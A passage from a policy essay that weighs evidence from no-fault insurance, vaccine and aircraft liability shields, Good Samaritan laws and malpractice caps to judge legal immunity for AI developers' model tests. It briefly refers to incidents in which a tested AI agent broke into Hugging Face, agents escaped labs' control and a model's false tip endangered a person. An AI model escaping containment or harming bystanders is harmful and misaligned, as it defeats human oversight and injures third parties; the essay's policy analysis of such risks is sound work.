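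This is textbook moral hazard, but the estimate is shaky. Together the two figures imply that a compulsory insurance law should raise deaths by about 5 per cent. When the economists measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, over a longer period, their main estimate was close to zero. They suggest that people who kept driving without insurance, now illegally, took more care and so offset some of the harm. That may be true, but the economists had no data on how those people drove.

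*On the Road Again*, a later study of a related question, found a result in the same direction as the 2 per cent estimate. It covers the states from 1982 to 2006 and found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of insurance that drivers must carry. The proposed reason is that some drivers had to buy more cover than they wanted and so had less to lose from a crash.

Compulsory insurance can still be worthwhile, because it pays victims who would otherwise get nothing from a driver without assets. But the evidence supports the earlier point that premiums need to reflect how careful the policyholder is. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss similarly thought states could keep no-fault if insurers charged much higher premiums to drivers with bad records.

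Hager doubts that this would work. Tickets and accidents depend so much on luck and local traffic that they are a poor guide to how dangerously someone drives, and finding out more would probably cost insurers more than it was worth. He also finds both sides of the debate inconsistent. An insured driver who fears a lawsuit mostly fears a higher premium, so it makes little sense to believe that only one of the two deters careless driving.

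### Deaths are an awkward measure

American no-fault laws could plausibly increase traffic deaths, even though they all still allow suits over deaths. Drivers who are safe from suits over most crashes have less reason to keep their distance, and crashes caused by tailgating, which usually do little more than dent a bumper, occasionally kill someone. But if drivers did become less careful, one would expect minor injuries to increase at least as much as deaths, and neither Gallo nor Loughran found such an increase.

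This would count heavily against the higher estimates if the injury figures were reliable, but they probably aren't. In Gallo's data, Massachusetts recorded 346 injury accidents per 100 million vehicle miles in 1970 and 220 in 1971, the year its no-fault law began, while its fatal accident rate fell by only 7 per cent. It is more likely that people stopped reporting minor injuries once they couldn't sue over them than that the state's roads became a third safer in a year. (Kentucky's injury figures moved the other way, from 78 to 108, when its law came in.) It is hard to judge a law by injury reports when the law changes what people report, so most researchers use deaths instead.

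The laws also varied in strength. A threshold of a few hundred dollars still lets most serious disputes go to court, while Michigan's law comes close to abolishing suits. A study that treats these laws as the same will underestimate the effect of a strict one. Cohen and Dehejia ranked the states by threshold and, like Landes, found more deaths where the limits on suits were stricter.

The difference between the two groups of states also shrank over time. RAND's 2010 retrospective, *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, reports that no-fault and tort states converged in how people litigated and in what they received for pain and suffering. If drivers in the two groups faced increasingly similar liability, studies that rely on later years had less of a difference to detect. The retrospective is mainly about costs. Injury costs under no-fault were 12 per cent higher than under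 tort in 1987 and 73 per cent higher in 2004, largely because of medical bills, as Insurance Journal explained. No-fault therefore failed at its main purpose of making insurance cheaper, but these figures don't show how people drove.

The problem with thresholds does not arise in New Zealand and Quebec, which abolished nearly all suits over road injuries, including fatal ones, in 1974 and 1978 respectively. Rose Anne Devlin found that road deaths rose under Quebec's law, and Ian McEwin found the same for no-fault in Australia and New Zealand. However, Quebec also began to charge good and bad drivers the same premium for injury cover. This made driving cheaper for the young and reckless, and some of the extra deaths may have occurred because more of them were on the road.

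A small rise in deaths still seems more likely than none. Two studies of American states that addressed important weaknesses in the earlier work both found a rise, as did the studies of places that abolished suits almost completely. Loughran's result is the best reason for doubt. An effect of about 5 per cent would fit Gallo's test and most of the positive findings, though the true figure for American states could well be zero.

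### Repeals have taught little so far

If no-fault made drivers careless, repealing it should have made them more careful. Nevada returned to tort law in 1980, Georgia in 1992, and Connecticut later. Cohen and Dehejia had data on the repeals in Nevada and Georgia but did not report the effect of repeal separately.

Colorado's repeal in 2003 has attracted the most attention, but the research on it wasn't about driving. Heaton and Helland (2019), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?*, studied medical treatment, which became more intensive when health insurers took over the bills. They found that the characteristics of car injuries hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against a large effect on driving, because they studied people who had already been hurt, not the number of crashes. The Insurance Research Council's *Impact of Colorado No-Fault Insurance Repeal Documented in New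 IRC Report* found that insurers paid 27 per cent less in injury claims per insured vehicle in 2004 than in 2002. But the repeal also changed who could claim, and from whom, so the fall doesn't show that people drove better. No study of a repeal seems to have measured its effect on traffic deaths.

### What carries over to AI developers

Drivers have unusually strong reasons to be careful even when nobody can sue them. A crash can kill them and their families, and they can lose their licences or go to prison. Most also have insurance, so a lawsuit costs them little directly. In the simplest version of the earlier precaution model, a 6 per cent rise in risk implies that the liability the laws removed was only about 6 per cent as large as everything else the driver stood to lose.

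An AI developer's engineers are rarely the people who get hurt. The victim of the July break-in was Hugging Face, not the OpenAI staff running the exam. Road users, by contrast, endanger one another, so a driver who loses the right to sue has a reason to look out for other people's mistakes. A developer lacks that reason when the risk runs only one way, as it did when Anthropic's false tip endangered an innocent person in Philadelphia. Immunity would therefore probably make more difference to a developer than to a driver.

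Companies also make safety decisions differently from drivers. Hager cites an old estimate that the average driver makes a mistake every two miles but is in a fatal crash only once every 16 million miles. Many of these mistakes are lapses of attention, and drivers rarely think about liability in the moment. He argues that liability works best on activities that people pursue for financial gain, which driving usually isn't. An AI developer decides in advance how isolated its test computers should be and how many people should watch them. Managers can compare the cost of these precautions with the possible damages, and lawyers can remind them to do so.

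There are also reasons to expect immunity to affect developers less than drivers. A careless developer could lose customers or be shut down for a month while an accident is investigated, and drivers hardly face these risks. The extent to which they make up for the absence of physical danger varies by company and can't be estimated from data on road deaths.

American no-fault laws removed many small claims and kept the largest, so they are closer to Ball's immunity with an upper limit than to the Illinois bill. Even if barring claims over minor injuries had no effect on driving, that would not show that a developer could safely be excused from paying for a disaster.

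## Evidence from manufacturers: vaccine injury schemes and small aircraft

Manufacturers plan for safety in advance, as AI developers do, so they should be a better guide than drivers to what developers would do under immunity. Congress shielded the makers of childhood vaccines from many lawsuits in 1986 and did the same for the makers of small aircraft in 1994.

### The 1986 vaccine Act

In the early 1980s American parents began suing in large numbers over DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). They blamed its pertussis component for seizures and brain damage. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that plaintiffs in vaccine lawsuits demanded $3.6 billion between 1980 and 1986. The effect on prices shows in a comparison with DT, a vaccine without the pertussis component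 that cost almost the same to make. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. By 1986 DTP cost $14.58 more (in 2008 dollars), and liability accounted for about 96 per cent of its price. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who opposes vaccine makers' legal immunity, quotes the Supreme Court's statement that one maker's potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Companies left the market, and Congress feared shortages.

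The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most of these lawsuits with a compensation scheme, which opened in October 1988. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* and Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* describe how it handles claims:

1. A federal tax on each dose, now 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, goes into a trust fund.
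2. People who believe a vaccine injured them claim against the government, not the maker, in the Court of Federal Claims.
3. Specialist judges compare the claim with an official table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If a listed injury began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove the cause. Nobody has to prove that the maker was careless.
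4. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer even if the claim fails.
5. The claimant either accepts the decision, which rules out suing the maker, or rejects it and goes to an ordinary court. A claimant can also leave if the judges have not decided within 240 days.

The fund has paid about $4.8 billion, and between 2006 and 2023 it compensated roughly one person for every million doses distributed, according to ProPublica. It costs much less to run than the lawsuits did. Before the Act, companies spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached a victim. In the scheme's first two decades, lawyers received about 6 cents per dollar of compensation, excluding the cost of running the court.

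The tax gives makers almost no reason to take care, because a company has never paid more when its own batches injured more children. At first the rate was based on the expected cost of injuries from each type of vaccine, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 6 cents for DT. Since 1998 it has been the same for every disease.

### The Bruesewitz decision

A claimant who rejects the scheme's decision can still sue over a badly made batch or, in limited circumstances, over poor warnings to doctors. The Act was less clear about whether claimants could sue over an allegedly unsafe vaccine design. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP injection in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents lost their claim under the scheme and sued the vaccine's maker, Wyeth, arguing that it should have offered a safer design.

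In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the Act blocks all such claims. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion left the improvement of vaccine designs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, and other federal bodies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that under the ruling nobody would make companies keep up with scientific advances, because the FDA does not require a vaccine to have the best design available.

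Her objection also applies to AI testing, where the most important precautions are design choices, such as how to isolate the computers and what an agent can reach from them. A regulator that checked only whether a set-up met a minimum standard would give the developer no reason to look for a better design.

### What came with the shield

Vaccine makers already worked under close supervision. A company needs the FDA's permission before it can test a vaccine on people. Trials grow in stages, typically from a few dozen healthy volunteers to more than a thousand people, and the FDA reviews the results before it grants a licence. The 1986 Act newly required doctors and vaccine makers to report certain reactions. It also allowed the government to order the recall of a dangerous batch and fine a company that disobeyed.

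The reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Researchers also search medical records for problems that nobody has reported. *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025) describes this and other layers of monitoring. This monitoring can work quickly. The FDA licensed the first vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, in August 1998. Reports soon linked it to a rare blockage of the bowel, and the maker withdrew it in October 1999.

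The Act also protects makers at a different stage from the one AI companies are asking about. The health secretary has to add a vaccine to the scheme within two years of a recommendation for routine use in children or pregnant women, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A vaccine against a new disease therefore goes through its first human trials while the maker is still liable under ordinary law. (COVID-19 vaccines were an exception because of the emergency PREP Act.)

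### When a regulator can replace liability

Philipson, Sun and Goldman set out the economic case for immunity. In their model, a company chooses the level of safety that minimises its production costs plus the damages it expects to pay, and a regulator sets a minimum. If the minimum is above the company's chosen level, liability doesn't make the product safer, and removing it only lowers the price. If the minimum is below that level, liability is keeping safety above the minimum, and immunity lets it fall.

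The hypothetical developer in the earlier example spends $2.2 million on precautions under patchy liability and $0.8 million under immunity. If a regulator requires at least $3 million, the developer spends $3 million with or without immunity, and the risk of an accident is 2.2 per cent. If the regulator requires at least $1.5 million, immunity cuts spending from $2.2 million to $1.5 million and raises the risk from 3.3 to 4.7 per cent.

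Real regulators can enforce only the precautions they can describe and check, not a total level of precaution. A rule that requires monitoring software, for example, doesn't ensure that anybody understands its alerts. Philipson and colleagues accept that immunity could reduce safety where lawsuits make up for poor enforcement. But they argue that the FDA usually requires more safety than lawsuits would, because drug companies seldom run more trials than it demands. That is reasonable evidence about trials, but not much evidence about care in manufacturing.

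### Did vaccines become less safe?

Two studies of this question reached opposite conclusions. Philipson and colleagues divided the VAERS reports for each childhood vaccine from 1990 to 2006 by the number of children of the recommended age. The five vaccines that predated the scheme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children, and the eight newer ones averaged 9.28. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

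*Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?* (DeLong, 2013) compared eight older vaccines with 21 newer ones and found that the newer ones had twice the rate of adverse events. The final version, *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (DeLong, 2017), also found a significantly higher rate. DeLong concluded that the policy was responsible, using Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups into a part explained by measured differences and a remainder. But the remainder can also come from anything the study didn't measure.

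Counts of adverse events are a poor basis for either conclusion. The FDA encourages people to report a health problem after a vaccination even if they are unsure that the vaccine caused it. Caplan and Reiss, in *Cut Off at The Evidence Pass*, argue that such reports can justify starting a study but cannot prove harm. The counts also depend on a vaccine's age, because when VAERS began in 1990, doctors had been using some of the older vaccines for decades and were less likely to report familiar side effects. VAERS has no reports from before the shield, so neither study could compare the same vaccine with and without the shield.

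A table in Philipson and colleagues' study shows how badly the measure can mislead. In the 1990s American doctors replaced DTP with DTaP, which causes fewer reactions because it contains purified parts of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole killed cells. Yet the table gives 8.43 reports per 100,000 for DTaP and only 4.35 for DTP, so the safer vaccine looks about twice as dangerous. One likely reason is that the study kept counting children as exposed to DTP until 2006, long after most doctors had stopped using it. For a rotavirus vaccine that it dates to 2006, the study also divides the number of reports by 36 million infants, about nine years of American births.

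A journal retracted another of DeLong's vaccine papers, which linked the HPV vaccine to fewer pregnancies, over serious statistical flaws, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts paper claiming a link between the HPV vaccine and lower pregnancy rates* (2019). This is a reason to want someone else to repeat DeLong's study of the liability shield, though it does not refute that study.

The replacement of DTP is better evidence than either set of averages. Companies put a safer pertussis vaccine through expensive trials, which they would have had little reason to do if they had no economic motive for safety. This counts against the claim by the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, that the Act removed that motive, and against Siri's similar argument. Doctors also switched from the oral polio vaccine, which in rare cases caused polio, to an injected one that could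 not.

However, official recommendations drove both changes, and a company that ignored them would have lost its market. Japan had used purified pertussis vaccines since 1981, so the idea also predated the Act's legal protection. And until the Bruesewitz decision, makers could not be sure that the Act protected them from claims over an outdated design. The two replacements therefore support the view that a strong regulator can create much of the pressure for safety that liability would, but they don't show that companies with legal immunity improve their products unprompted.

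### More clinical trials

Immunity can also affect how much testing companies do. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), counted new clinical trials of vaccines from 1983 to 1999. Six groups of vaccines benefited from one of three policies: the 1986 Act, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccination. Compared with vaccines that no policy affected, each of the six gained about 1.2 trials a year on top of an earlier average of 0.5, which Finkelstein calls a 2.5-fold increase. The policies had no clear effect on earlier stages of research.

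Only one of those policies concerned liability, so the headline figure does not isolate the shield's effect. The yearly counts are more informative. Trials of measles-mumps-rubella vaccines stayed at about one every four years, and trials of polio vaccines hardly increased. Companies started two trials of pertussis vaccines in the five years to 1987 and 14 in the next three years. Trials of diphtheria-tetanus vaccines also rose, but many of these were probably the same trials as the pertussis ones, because Finkelstein counts a combined vaccine under each disease.

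The shield's effect therefore shows up mainly in the one family of vaccines with by far the worst liability problem, which is roughly what its supporters would predict. DeLong (2018), in *Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?*, found that investors also responded. A vaccine maker's shares gained more from a new licence after the Act than before it, while there was no such change for drug companies that made no vaccines.

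### The scheme since 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a prominent critic of vaccines, promised to overhaul the scheme in July 2025 (Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025)). He later dismissed four of the nine members of its advisory commission, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *RFK Jr.’s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger*. He has also suggested adding autism to the injury table, although scientific evidence for a link is lacking. Critics fear that a surge in claims would overwhelm the court and drive vaccine makers out of the market (Environmental Health News' *Kennedy’s proposed vaccine court overhaul could trigger lawsuits and disrupt supply*).

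Kennedy can change the table by regulation, but other reforms need Congress (Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*). A House bill, the *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), would move COVID-19 vaccine claims into the scheme.

The government has also changed the childhood vaccination schedule, which led to litigation and a dispute over vaccine makers' legal protection. Siri argues that the scheme does not cover a vaccine that is no longer routinely recommended, which would let injured people sue its maker. Other lawyers reply that makers keep their protection until the government formally amends the table (Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*). A new vaccine takes seven or eight years to get from its first clinical trial to approval, so a company starting one now has to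 guess whether the protection will still exist when the vaccine is approved.

If some vaccines lost their legal protection while others kept it, economists could compare the two groups, a comparison the 1986 Act never made possible. But they would need a measure of safety other than the number of reported side effects. In October 2026 the health department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Paying for reports will probably increase their number even if the vaccines don't change.

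### Small aircraft after 1994

By the early 1990s, the average small aircraft in America was more than 24 years old, and its manufacturer could be sued over a crash no matter how old the plane was. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in planes with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old. The law immediately covered about two-thirds of the fleet.

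The age limit created an unusually good natural experiment, because a plane turning 18 had no effect on anyone's right to sue before 1994 but did afterwards. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) compared the accident rates of planes on either side of the limit, before and after the law, controlling for model, year of manufacture and the way accident risk changes with age. Accidents fell by 13.6 per cent when the maker became immune, according to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

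In an earlier version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok estimated the fall at about 11 per cent and tested it in several ways. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law passed showed almost the same drop as those it covered immediately. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the drop disappeared. A simple comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15 per cent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

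The explanation is moral hazard among owners and pilots. An owner who could no longer expect damages from Cessna had more to lose from a crash. After the law, owners retired more of their old planes, and pilots flew old planes much less at night. Records of seat-belt use exist only for accidents, so to learn about pilots' other habits on ordinary flights, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators blamed on weather alone. The pilots in those crashes should be fairly typical. Among them, those flying planes whose makers could no longer be sued were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

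### The planes were already built

This result does not show that immune manufacturers stay careful. The makers had designed and built these planes at least 18 years before their liability ended, so they could no longer make them less safe. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case because it isolates the behaviour of owners and pilots. In their model, moving losses from the maker to the owner makes the owner more careful and the maker less careful, so accidents can rise or fall.

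A company designing a new plane in 1995 still faced 18 years of liability for it. The law weakened its incentive to be careful mainly for parts that wear out late, such as a wing that might crack after 25 years. Immunity for AI testing would instead protect the developer first, while it was making most of its safety decisions, and expose it to lawsuits only later.

Congress also kept the right to sue the maker for people on the ground injured by a falling plane, however old the plane is. This is the remaining liability that matters most for the comparison with AI. The law took away claims only from people who had chosen to fly. An AI bill on the same model would block suits by people who agreed to take part in a test, but bystanders such as Hugging Face could still sue.

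### Liability can also keep safer products off the market

Liability made new planes so expensive that more people may have died as a result. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that makers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, and they say this reduced sales of new planes by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some people built planes from kits, and these planes crash more often.

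The link between old planes and accidents is plausible. The claim that liability caused the whole collapse in sales is less certain, because the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates. If liability caused only half of the lost sales, it caused correspondingly fewer accidents.

Medical implants provide a clearer case. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, which broke down in patients' bodies. When Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large chemical companies stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for new implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices.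 In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers whose materials met the buyer's specifications.

The suppliers gave up so easily because implants brought them very little money and could cost them a great deal. In AI testing, outside evaluators are closest to that position. One of them, METR, took no payment for investigating the July break-in. Immunity for evaluators might preserve useful work with little loss of safety, provided that it did not cover their own recklessness. The developer has much more reason to keep testing despite the risk of a lawsuit, because it stands to profit from the model.

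### AI testing has no equivalent of the FDA

Shielding vaccine makers from lawsuits is defensible because the FDA checks their products. It sees the plan for a trial before the first volunteer gets an injection, and it can stop the trial. No AI regulator yet does this for tests of new models. Without a binding minimum safety standard, Philipson and colleagues' argument no longer applies, and an immune developer's care depends on how much it would itself lose if something went wrong.

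A regulator could change that without copying the FDA in every respect, but it would need to know enough about containment to set a minimum above what developers would choose under present law, and have access to their test computers to enforce it. Approving written safety plans would not be enough, because developers might not carry out the monitoring the plans describe.

The benefit that Helland and Tabarrok found is even harder to reproduce in AI testing. Pilots could respond to losing their right to sue by flying less at night or wearing a seat belt. Outsiders don't know when an AI test is running or whether it will affect them, and Hugging Face could not have gone offline for as long as OpenAI's test lasted.

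Lawmakers originally created both shields because manufacturers were leaving the market. A vaccine maker facing potential liability of 200 times annual sales could reasonably decide that the business was not worth the risk. There is little sign of AI developers leaving for this reason, and ordinary liability did not stop OpenAI from running an exam as large as the one in July.

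## Evidence from rescuers and doctors: Good Samaritan laws and malpractice immunity

Fear of lawsuits can deter rescuers as well as manufacturers, so state legislatures protect people who stop to help an injured stranger. Doctors in many states have more limited protection, and detailed hospital records let researchers see how these doctors' patients fared.

### Good Samaritan statutes

American tort law generally doesn't require a bystander to save a drowning stranger. The law professor David Hyman wrote in *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) that this rule is unpopular but prevails in most states. A bystander who does help must take reasonable care, and the victim can sue if careless help makes the injury worse, so doing nothing is legally safer than helping.

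Good Samaritan statutes remove most of that risk. California passed the first in 1959, for doctors, and every state now has one. They usually protect people who give emergency help in good faith, without pay and without already having a duty to the victim. An off-duty nurse who treats a crash victim at the roadside would normally qualify, but a nurse on shift in an emergency room would not. (Separate laws protect people who report drug overdoses.)

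The wording of a Good Samaritan law can determine whether a rescuer is protected. In 2004 a Californian pulled a co-worker out of a crashed car because she feared it would explode. The co-worker, who ended up paralysed, blamed the rescue and sued her. The state's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2008 because it read California's law as covering only medical help. The legislature amended the law the next year to protect ordinary rescuers who give medical or non-medical help.

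### The gross-negligence exception

Most of these statutes block claims for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence, which California's courts define as a lack of even "scant care" or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. For example, a volunteer who moves a crash victim too hastily has probably been negligent at worst, while one who attempts surgery with a penknife when an ambulance is about to arrive may well have been grossly negligent.

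This leniency makes sense for rescuers, who act within seconds and often have no training. A developer plans a test over weeks and can consult specialists, so there is less reason to forgive its ordinary mistakes.

The exception for gross negligence in effect replaces the usual standard of care with a lower one. In the earlier worked example, the risk of an accident was 1.5 per cent if the developer met the negligence standard and 6.7 per cent under complete immunity. Suppose a law shields developers from liability for everything except gross negligence, and courts treat spending below $1.5 million as grossly negligent. The developer then spends exactly $1.5 million, and the risk is 4.7 per cent. It would spend that much even if grossly negligent developers paid for only 2 per cent of the harm they caused, because it would have spent $0.8 million anyway to protect its own interests, and the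 rest costs it little. The exception therefore needs very little enforcement to work, but it prevents less than half of the increase in risk that complete immunity would cause.

Real courts draw the line between ordinary and gross negligence less precisely, and that uncertainty may make some developers more careful. But courts decide whether a lapse is extreme enough to be gross negligence partly by looking at what others in the same business do. OpenAI could answer Hugging Face that its lapse was not extreme because other laboratories had also lost control of their agents. If the whole industry is careless, an exception for gross negligence will protect the public only when the statute lists failures that always qualify, such as continuing a test after discovering that an agent has escaped.

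### Do the laws make people help more, or help worse?

Hyman's *Rescue Without Law* (2006) is the best-known study of how often Americans help strangers. According to the University of Illinois, Hyman spent more than four years reviewing records and concluded that ordinary people routinely rescue others, contrary to popular belief. Hyman also asked whether rescue was more common in Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota, the three states that then had a general duty to rescue.

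That comparison concerns laws that punish people for not helping, and we can learn little from it about laws that protect those who do, because every state already had a Good Samaritan statute when Hyman was writing. Hyman's main finding, that people readily help even where no law requires it, still suggests that the law has a modest effect on whether they help. It is harder to say whether they would help as readily without any legal protection.

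How well bystanders help is more relevant to AI testing than whether they help, and researchers have hardly measured it. Ambulance crews may record whether a bystander attempted CPR, but they seldom know how well the bystander performed it. Good Samaritan laws therefore provide almost no evidence on whether immunity makes people careless.

### Patients who cannot sue

Medicine provides a much better test. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American service members, who cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. A 1950 Supreme Court decision bars them from suing the government over injuries connected with their service, and courts apply it to this treatment. Their families can sue over treatment in the same hospitals, and service members themselves can sue if the military sends them to a civilian hospital.

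The two economists focused on hospital inpatients and used records from 2003 to 2013 to compare the treatment of service members on and off base. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways, they then subtracted the difference between on-base and off-base treatment for family members and other patients who could sue in both places. The remaining difference should reflect the right to sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who couldn't sue received about 5 per cent less care overall and 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. The economists found no evidence that these patients died or returned to hospital more often.

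Because sicker patients might choose different hospitals, Frakes and Gruber repeated their analysis in an appendix for conditions that can't wait. The reduction in treatment was still about 2 to 4 per cent. They also studied the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed some service members into civilian care, but this evidence is harder to interpret. After a closure, service members living nearby received 3 to 4 per cent more treatment relative to other patients, but only about 13 in every 100 had moved out of military hospitals as a result. Those who moved would each have had to receive at least a quarter more treatment to produce that rise, so something besides the right to sue may have changed.

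The finding on outcomes is also weaker than it sounds. These patients were fairly young and healthy. Fewer than 1 in 200 died within 90 days, and about 1.5 in 100 suffered a recorded safety incident, such as a complication that good care usually prevents. If immunity had made such incidents 10 per cent more common, it would have added only about three per 2,000 hospital stays, which a study could easily miss. The economists accept that their results on outcomes are not conclusive.

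Immunity also leaves military doctors under a good deal of other pressure. They still need medical licences, and their superiors can discipline them. They don't pay damages themselves even when a lawsuit is allowed, because family members have to sue the government instead. The ban on lawsuits therefore mainly spares them from being accused, which doctors seem to dread even when they pay nothing. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) found that Chinese doctors became more defensive for a short time after a lawsuit, whether their hospital won or lost. They reacted far more strongly to a violent attack on a colleague.

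Congress has since given service members a limited way to claim compensation from the military (Casemine, *Beck v. United States and the "Enhanced Force" of Statutory Stare Decisis*), but the ban on lawsuits remains. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case challenging it (SCOTUSblog, *Beck v. United States*).

### Damage caps and injuries in hospital

Many states have reduced doctors' liability less drastically, by capping what patients can collect for pain and suffering. Patients can still sue and recover all their medical bills and lost wages, but lawyers turn down more cases when the likely award is small.

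Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005. They measured these injuries with Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital billing records to count mishaps that good care can usually avoid. In an earlier version of the paper, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell, the injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent compared with 26 states that had not adopted caps in those years. Deaths did not rise noticeably.

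Care got worse gradually, as one would expect if hospitals relaxed their safety programmes over time. Relias Media reports that care worsened both where lawsuits are likely and where they are not. Hospitals may have cut back on safety in all areas. But something else could have made care worse in these five states, since a cap should matter least where patients seldom sue. Zabinski and Black concede that another change in health care or regulation could be responsible.

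Engstrom gives further reasons for doubt. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums seldom depend on their own records. The threat of a lawsuit is already weak, so weakening it further would probably have little effect on an individual surgeon.

Hospitals' decisions may be a better explanation. Hospitals choose how many nurses to employ and how much to spend on preventing infections, and many large ones pay claims out of their own funds. A cap on damages saves these hospitals money directly, whereas an insured surgeon may hardly notice it.

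Jack Needleman, a health policy researcher at UCLA, estimates that caps lead to 16 per cent more injuries. From that figure, he estimated that California could save up to $245 million a year by repealing its cap, according to the UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *California malpractice cap on noneconomic losses associated with 16% more adverse events* (2022). This assumes that repealing a cap from 1975 would reduce injuries by as much as new caps increased them elsewhere. California began raising its cap in 2023, so researchers may soon be able to test that assumption.

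### Births

Using American birth records from 1989 to 2001, Currie and Macleod (2006) found in *First Do No Harm?* that caps on damages increased caesareans by about 5 per cent. If doctors performed the operation mainly for fear of lawsuits, the caps should have made it less common.

They suggest that doctors operated more because they had less fear of being sued. A caesarean earns the doctor roughly twice the fee of a normal delivery and can take place at a convenient hour, and the fear of a lawsuit had kept doctors from performing one when the mother did not need it.

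A different reform improved care. Under joint and several liability, a patient injured by several parties can collect the whole award from any of them, so a careless doctor may pay nothing because the patient collects from the wealthier hospital. Several states changed the rule so that only a party at least half to blame could owe the full amount. This tied each party's liability more closely to its own conduct. Caesareans fell by about 7 per cent, and preventable complications such as excessive bleeding also fell. The rate of complications that doctors cannot prevent, such as breech position, did not change, which makes it more likely that doctors were taking more care.

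It is less clear whether the caps harmed mothers. Complications increased in some versions of the analysis, but the result depended on which large states were in the sample. Neither reform had a clear effect on babies' health.

Research on births is inconclusive overall. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 findings, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) counted ten results in which limits on liability reduced caesareans and similar procedures, ten in which they increased them, and 30 with no clear effect. One of the increases comes from a later study of military hospitals, in which Frakes and Gruber found that immunity led to more caesareans but had no measurable effect on mothers' or babies' health.

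### Why some studies find waste and others find harm

Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on pain-and-suffering damages generally reduce treatment without making patients worse off. A hospital association funded their research, but they also report findings its members would not welcome, including one study's finding that linked caps to more deaths from medical and surgical complications.

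Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different outcomes. Outside obstetrics, most of the studies that found no harm from damage caps measured deaths. Most medical mistakes don't kill anyone, and Zabinski and Black would also have found no harm if they had counted only deaths. Judging an AI immunity law only by the number of disasters could similarly miss a large increase in small escapes.

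It also matters whether the change in liability applied to all of a hospital's patients. In the military study, a doctor could order fewer scans for a soldier than for a soldier's wife. But the hospital could not clean its operating theatre less thoroughly for soldiers alone, and it remained liable to its other patients. The study therefore had little chance of detecting a decline in precautions that protect all patients. A damage cap reduces a hospital's liability to every patient, so it can weaken those shared precautions. Immunity for AI testing would resemble the cap in this respect, because it would cover a developer's whole testing programme.

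Texas, Georgia and South Carolina gave paid professionals something closer to Good Samaritan protection by requiring many emergency-room patients to prove gross negligence. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, this had no detectable effect on the use of scans and other tests, and charges per visit fell only in Georgia. Doctors may have kept ordering tests out of habit, or because they thought their patients needed them. These results concern the amount of treatment and don't measure whether doctors injured more people.

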